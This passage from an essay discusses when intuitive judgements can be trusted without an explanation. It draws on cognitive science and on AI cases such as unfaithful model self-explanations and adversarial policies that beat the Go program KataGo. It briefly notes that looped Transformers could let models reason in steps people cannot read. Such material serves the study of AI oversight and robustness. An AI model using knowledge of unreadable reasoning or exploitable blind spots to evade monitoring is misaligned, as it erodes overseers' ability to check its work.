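Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass a model's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can calculate more before it writes anything. Several AI safety experts told Fortune that they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow models' reasoning at all. With enough loops, a model could do long calculations without writing any steps, so readers could no longer assume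 that the written steps were necessary.

### The 2017 prediction

Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 is almost exactly what Joe in Australia predicted, because it describes how someone could get 95. He also expected the real reason to be too complicated to convey, but Claude's actual method can be described in a few sentences, in words Claude uses all the time. In this case the self-report claim is true, but the expressibility and portability claims are false of the method that researchers found.

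His prediction is wrong about some other cases. A model can sometimes name a concept that researchers have planted in it, and when a task is too long to do internally, it has to use steps that people can read. AlphaGo never wrote notes for itself, so he had no reason to allow for such steps in a prediction about AlphaGo. If AlphaGo had learned to talk from human commentary, it would probably have explained move 37 as a commentator would. Listeners would have needed the record of its calculations to tell whether the explanation was true.

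## What is an account for, and when can a judgement be trusted without one?

If AlphaGo had explained move 37 as a commentator would, the explanation might have been wrong about how AlphaGo chose the move but still useful to someone learning Go. Joe in Australia allowed for this when he wrote that people use predicate logic mainly to communicate with others and with their future selves. For those purposes, a reconstruction may work as well as a faithful account.

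### What a reconstruction is good for

An account lets people check a conclusion without trusting whoever reached it. Other people can count the squares of each colour, even though they can't inspect the chess player's first impression. The account also helps her when she returns to the problem a year later. If she wrote down the colouring argument, she can check it and apply it to a ten-by-ten board or to other pairs of missing squares, whereas if she wrote only "impossible", she has to trust her earlier self or start again.

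Spelling out an answer can also expose a mistake. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that about half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT get this wrong, as do about 90% at some less selective ones. Adding up the two prices would have shown them the mistake, however they had reached their first answer.

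An account can also help a listener learn to make the same judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who noticed dangerous infections in babies before blood tests showed them. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked them about particular incidents and pieced together a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital and wrote a training programme for new nurses, which has spread widely.

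The cues are partly the researchers' inferences, so they may not match exactly what the nurses responded to. New nurses can still use them, just as the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero without a full record of its calculations. But accuracy about the process matters more for teaching than for checking. The colouring proof is sound however anyone thought of it, but a trainee who learns a cue that experienced nurses don't use will do badly unless the cue happens to work.

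### Reasoning as something people do for one another

Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why do humans reason?* that reasoning is mainly for exchanging accounts with other people. They define reasoning as accepting a conclusion while being aware of an argument for it. People make most inferences without being aware of any premises, as when they recognise a face or understand a sentence. Mercier and Sperber think that even reasoning rests on intuition, because at some point a person has to see, without further argument, that a conclusion follows.

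Mercier and Sperber's theory starts with a problem in communication. Listeners gain from believing what others tell them, but speakers can lie or be mistaken. Listeners therefore consider how far they trust the speaker, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust enough can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept, and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. Mercier and Sperber believe that the human ability to reason evolved mainly to produce and judge such arguments.

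If they are right, people will look for reasons that support what they already think, and will be easily satisfied with those reasons. They will be more demanding of other people's arguments, and will reason better when they can argue with others.

Some of the best evidence comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or just E. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

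Groups seem to do well partly because their members respond to good arguments, and not only because they follow whoever seems most confident. In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier gave people written arguments against their answers to reasoning problems, with no sign of how confident the writer was. Many people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while hardly anyone who had been right switched to a wrong one.

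Two years later, Trouche and Mercier worked with Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, who had earlier swapped the photographs of faces. Participants gave arguments for their answers to several problems, then judged what they believed were other people's arguments, although one was their own. Of the participants who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong.

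This evidence is about how people reason now, and it also fits other evolutionary histories. People might favour their own side simply because supporting reasons come to mind more easily. Even if reasoning evolved for argument, people may since have put it to other uses, such as thinking through a difficult decision alone. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning can have other benefits, but doubt that these explain why it is so one-sided.

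A harder objection is that a good advocate should foresee what the other side will say, so failing to notice flaws in one's own case looks like a weakness even in an argument. Mercier has replied that it is often more efficient to offer a simple reason first and improve it if the listener objects. Experiments in which people judge arguments can also be hard to interpret. A participant may reject an argument because she disbelieves one of its premises, and her rejection then doesn't show whether she can tell that the conclusion follows from them.

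Evidence suggests that people find flaws more easily in other people's arguments than in their own, and this matters here whether or not the evolutionary story is true. If the chess player finds a long proof that satisfies her, she may have overlooked a gap. We can be more confident in the proof if people who expected a covering to exist have looked for a mistake and found none.

### Should people have to show their reasoning?

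Readers can look for mistakes only if a writer gives them enough to work with. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who checks the claims in non-fiction books for her blog, calls this quality *epistemic legibility*, and stresses in *Epistemic Legibility* (2022) that a legible claim can still be false. If a writer gives an exact figure for England's national income in 1700 and names the tax records and method behind it, a reader can check each part, whereas a reader who doubts a bare statement that England was historically rich doesn't know where to begin.

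Van Nostrand thinks Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is very wrong, but praises Dweck for describing exactly what her experimenters said to the children, because this lets critics say precisely what they object to. Van Nostrand contrasts this with health agencies, which claimed early in the covid pandemic that the virus couldn't be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns, but didn't say where this limit came from. A researcher eventually traced it to what was probably its source, studies of tuberculosis, which has to travel deeper into the lungs than most infections. Van Nostrand argues that people could have corrected the mistake much more easily if the agencies had given their source from the start.

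Her standard allows "gut feeling" as a reason, provided the writer says that's what it is. She regrets that when she had no source for something she believed, she used to search online and link to the first article that agreed with her. Such an article might contain good grounds for her belief, but her belief wasn't based on it, and she wouldn't necessarily have changed her mind if someone had discredited it. She now thinks it is more honest to write that she believes something and only vaguely remembers why.

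She grants that legibility has drawbacks. It takes time and can make writing dull, and people who reveal exactly what would convince them are easier to deceive. Demanding it too early can also lead people to abandon a promising idea before anyone has developed it.

Kulveit wrote *Limits to Legibility* partly as a reply to her. He expects that people who have to justify everything will invent reasons for conclusions they reached by intuition, and that their judgement will get worse. A Go master who played only the moves he could best justify would be a much weaker player. Kulveit relies on examples and his comparison with AlphaGo rather than experiments, but the jam tasting is a small real case in which students who wrote down their reasons agreed less with the expert tasters.

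He also worries that an expert may give up a reliable intuition when someone refutes a weak argument she invented under pressure to defend it, although the intuition never depended on that argument.

### One intuition, reported three ways

Kulveit imagines a woman who doubts that an acquaintance should adopt Getting Things Done, a system for organising tasks, and gives three versions of her conversation with a friend. In the first, she says only that she feels it won't do the acquaintance any good, so the friend can only trust her or not.

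In the second, she tries to be legible. She mentions two Twitter threads, one about research on similar techniques failing to replicate and another about research suggesting that people who over-organise their lives are less creative. The friend replies that these studies are weak, and she abandons her view, even though the threads had little to do with why she held it.

In the third, she admits she can't explain her feeling, but says where she thinks it comes from. She has met about a hundred people on various courses, and similar feelings she had in the past were right more than half the time.

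The friend still doesn't know what it is about this man that worries her, but can now usefully ask whether the people on the courses were like him and whether she found out how they got on. "More than half" also needs something to compare it with. Suppose the system failed for 70 of the hundred people. Predicting failure every time would have been right in 70% of cases, so a bad feeling that was right 70% of the time would add nothing.

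But suppose she had a bad feeling about 40 of the hundred people, and the system failed for 34 of those 40 (85%) and for 36 of the other 60 (60%). The friend would then have good reason to listen to her, even though neither of them knows what she is responding to.

These numbers would be more convincing if she had written down her predictions in advance, because people easily forget hunches that turned out to be wrong. She could also make the prediction more specific. If she says the man will use the system for two weeks and then stop, the friend can check whether she was right.

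Van Nostrand broadly agreed with Kulveit in a comment on his essay. She and her closest friends often say things they can't justify and then work out together what they mean, sometimes over months. When people write for strangers, though, she relies heavily on legibility and track record. She is particularly wary of people who switch between the two. They appeal to their intuition and record when others call their argument unclear, but if others point out that their record is poor, they reply that past mistakes don't make them wrong now and that critics must engage with the argument.

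Someone who argues like this never has to give up a conclusion. To prevent this, we can ask people to say in advance what they are relying on. The woman in Kulveit's example might say she relies on her experience with a hundred people. If her predictions about them turn out to have been no better than chance, she should then be less sure of her view, even if she can also offer an argument about Twitter threads.

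### Where practice produces reliable intuition

Even a good record justifies trust only if we can expect it to continue. Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when we can. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions served them well. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

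Both accept Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. They conclude that an expert can develop it only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to provide reliable cues to what is happening or what will happen next. The expert also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues, though nobody has to be able to state them.

An expert's confidence in a judgement is not a reason to trust it. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about individual candidates afterwards. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make them very sure.

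| Judge | Are there reliable cues? | Is there practice with clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| A chess master assessing a position | Yes, because the rules are fixed and good positions tend to win | Yes, over thousands of hours, with a result at the end of each game |
| An expert forecasting politics decades ahead | Few, if any | Very little, because most results come too late to learn from |
| A Go program assessing a position | Yes, for the same reasons as in chess | Yes, over millions of games, but mostly against itself |

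In a study that lasted many years, Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who simply read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They argue that no one could have foreseen the history of the twentieth century, because it would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls.

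Tetlock's result alone doesn't prove this, since experts who get almost no feedback would do badly even if good cues existed. He later found that some people can forecast political events well up to about a year ahead, and they had many questions to practise on. But neither explanation, a lack of good cues or a lack of feedback, gives us a reason to trust an expert's feeling about politics in 2060.

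Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them and would have made his predictions look accurate.

An expert may also be skilled at only part of a job. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and an auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that most professional skill is uneven, and that both professionals and observers have difficulty seeing where it ends. When cues are too weak for reliable intuition, a formula may still do better than an expert, as one did with Goldberg's psychologists, but it will often be wrong too.

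### The Go program that lost to bad players

KataGo seems to meet both conditions about as well as any judge could, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that it loses badly to certain kinds of unusual play. Human amateurs can beat the paper's computer opponent, yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to search enough to be much stronger than any human player. When KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

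One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied records of these games and learned to play the same way without a computer's help. The researcher won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked version of KataGo. They could win even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

In the games it lost to the computer opponent, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. It often changed this estimate only one move before the decisive loss. These estimates were therefore as poor a guide as Kahneman's confidence about officer candidates.

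KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After the researchers trained that opponent further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo searched much more in those games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs: the developers' method with more training, nine rounds in which the program and its opponent took turns to improve, and a different type of neural network. Some protected the program against opponents it had trained on, but none withstood newly trained ones. After the nine rounds, the program rarely lost to the earlier opponents, but a new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of its games against it.

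The repairs did make some attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that one new opponent won 65% of its games against a repaired version of KataGo, but only 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as much.

The programmer Bram Cohen argues in *The weakness of AI Go programs* that this weakness comes from the programs' design rather than from a single fault that someone could patch. Go programs have excellent intuition about positions and are extremely good at looking ahead, but he thinks nothing properly connects the two abilities. A person can work out what will happen in one area of the board and then revise her opinion of the whole position. None of the three repairs changed this part of the design, so their failure fits Cohen's explanation but doesn't test it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because an opponent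 that chooses moves exactly as the program does gives it little incentive to explore unusual positions.

KataGo's record may still have been an accurate guide to ordinary games. If a program wins 1,000 games in a row, we can be about 95% confident that it would lose fewer than three in every 1,000 games of the same kind. But we learn very little about other kinds of games, which an opponent looking for a weakness will try to play. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited this weakness.

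An explanation might have revealed KataGo's mistake sooner. Tseng and colleagues write that people can understand the danger and easily tell novices how to avoid it. If KataGo had produced an explanation for evaluating its stones as safe, an amateur could probably have pointed out the mistake. But the explanation would have had to be faithful, because the amateur would have found nothing wrong with sensible reasons that played no part in the evaluation.
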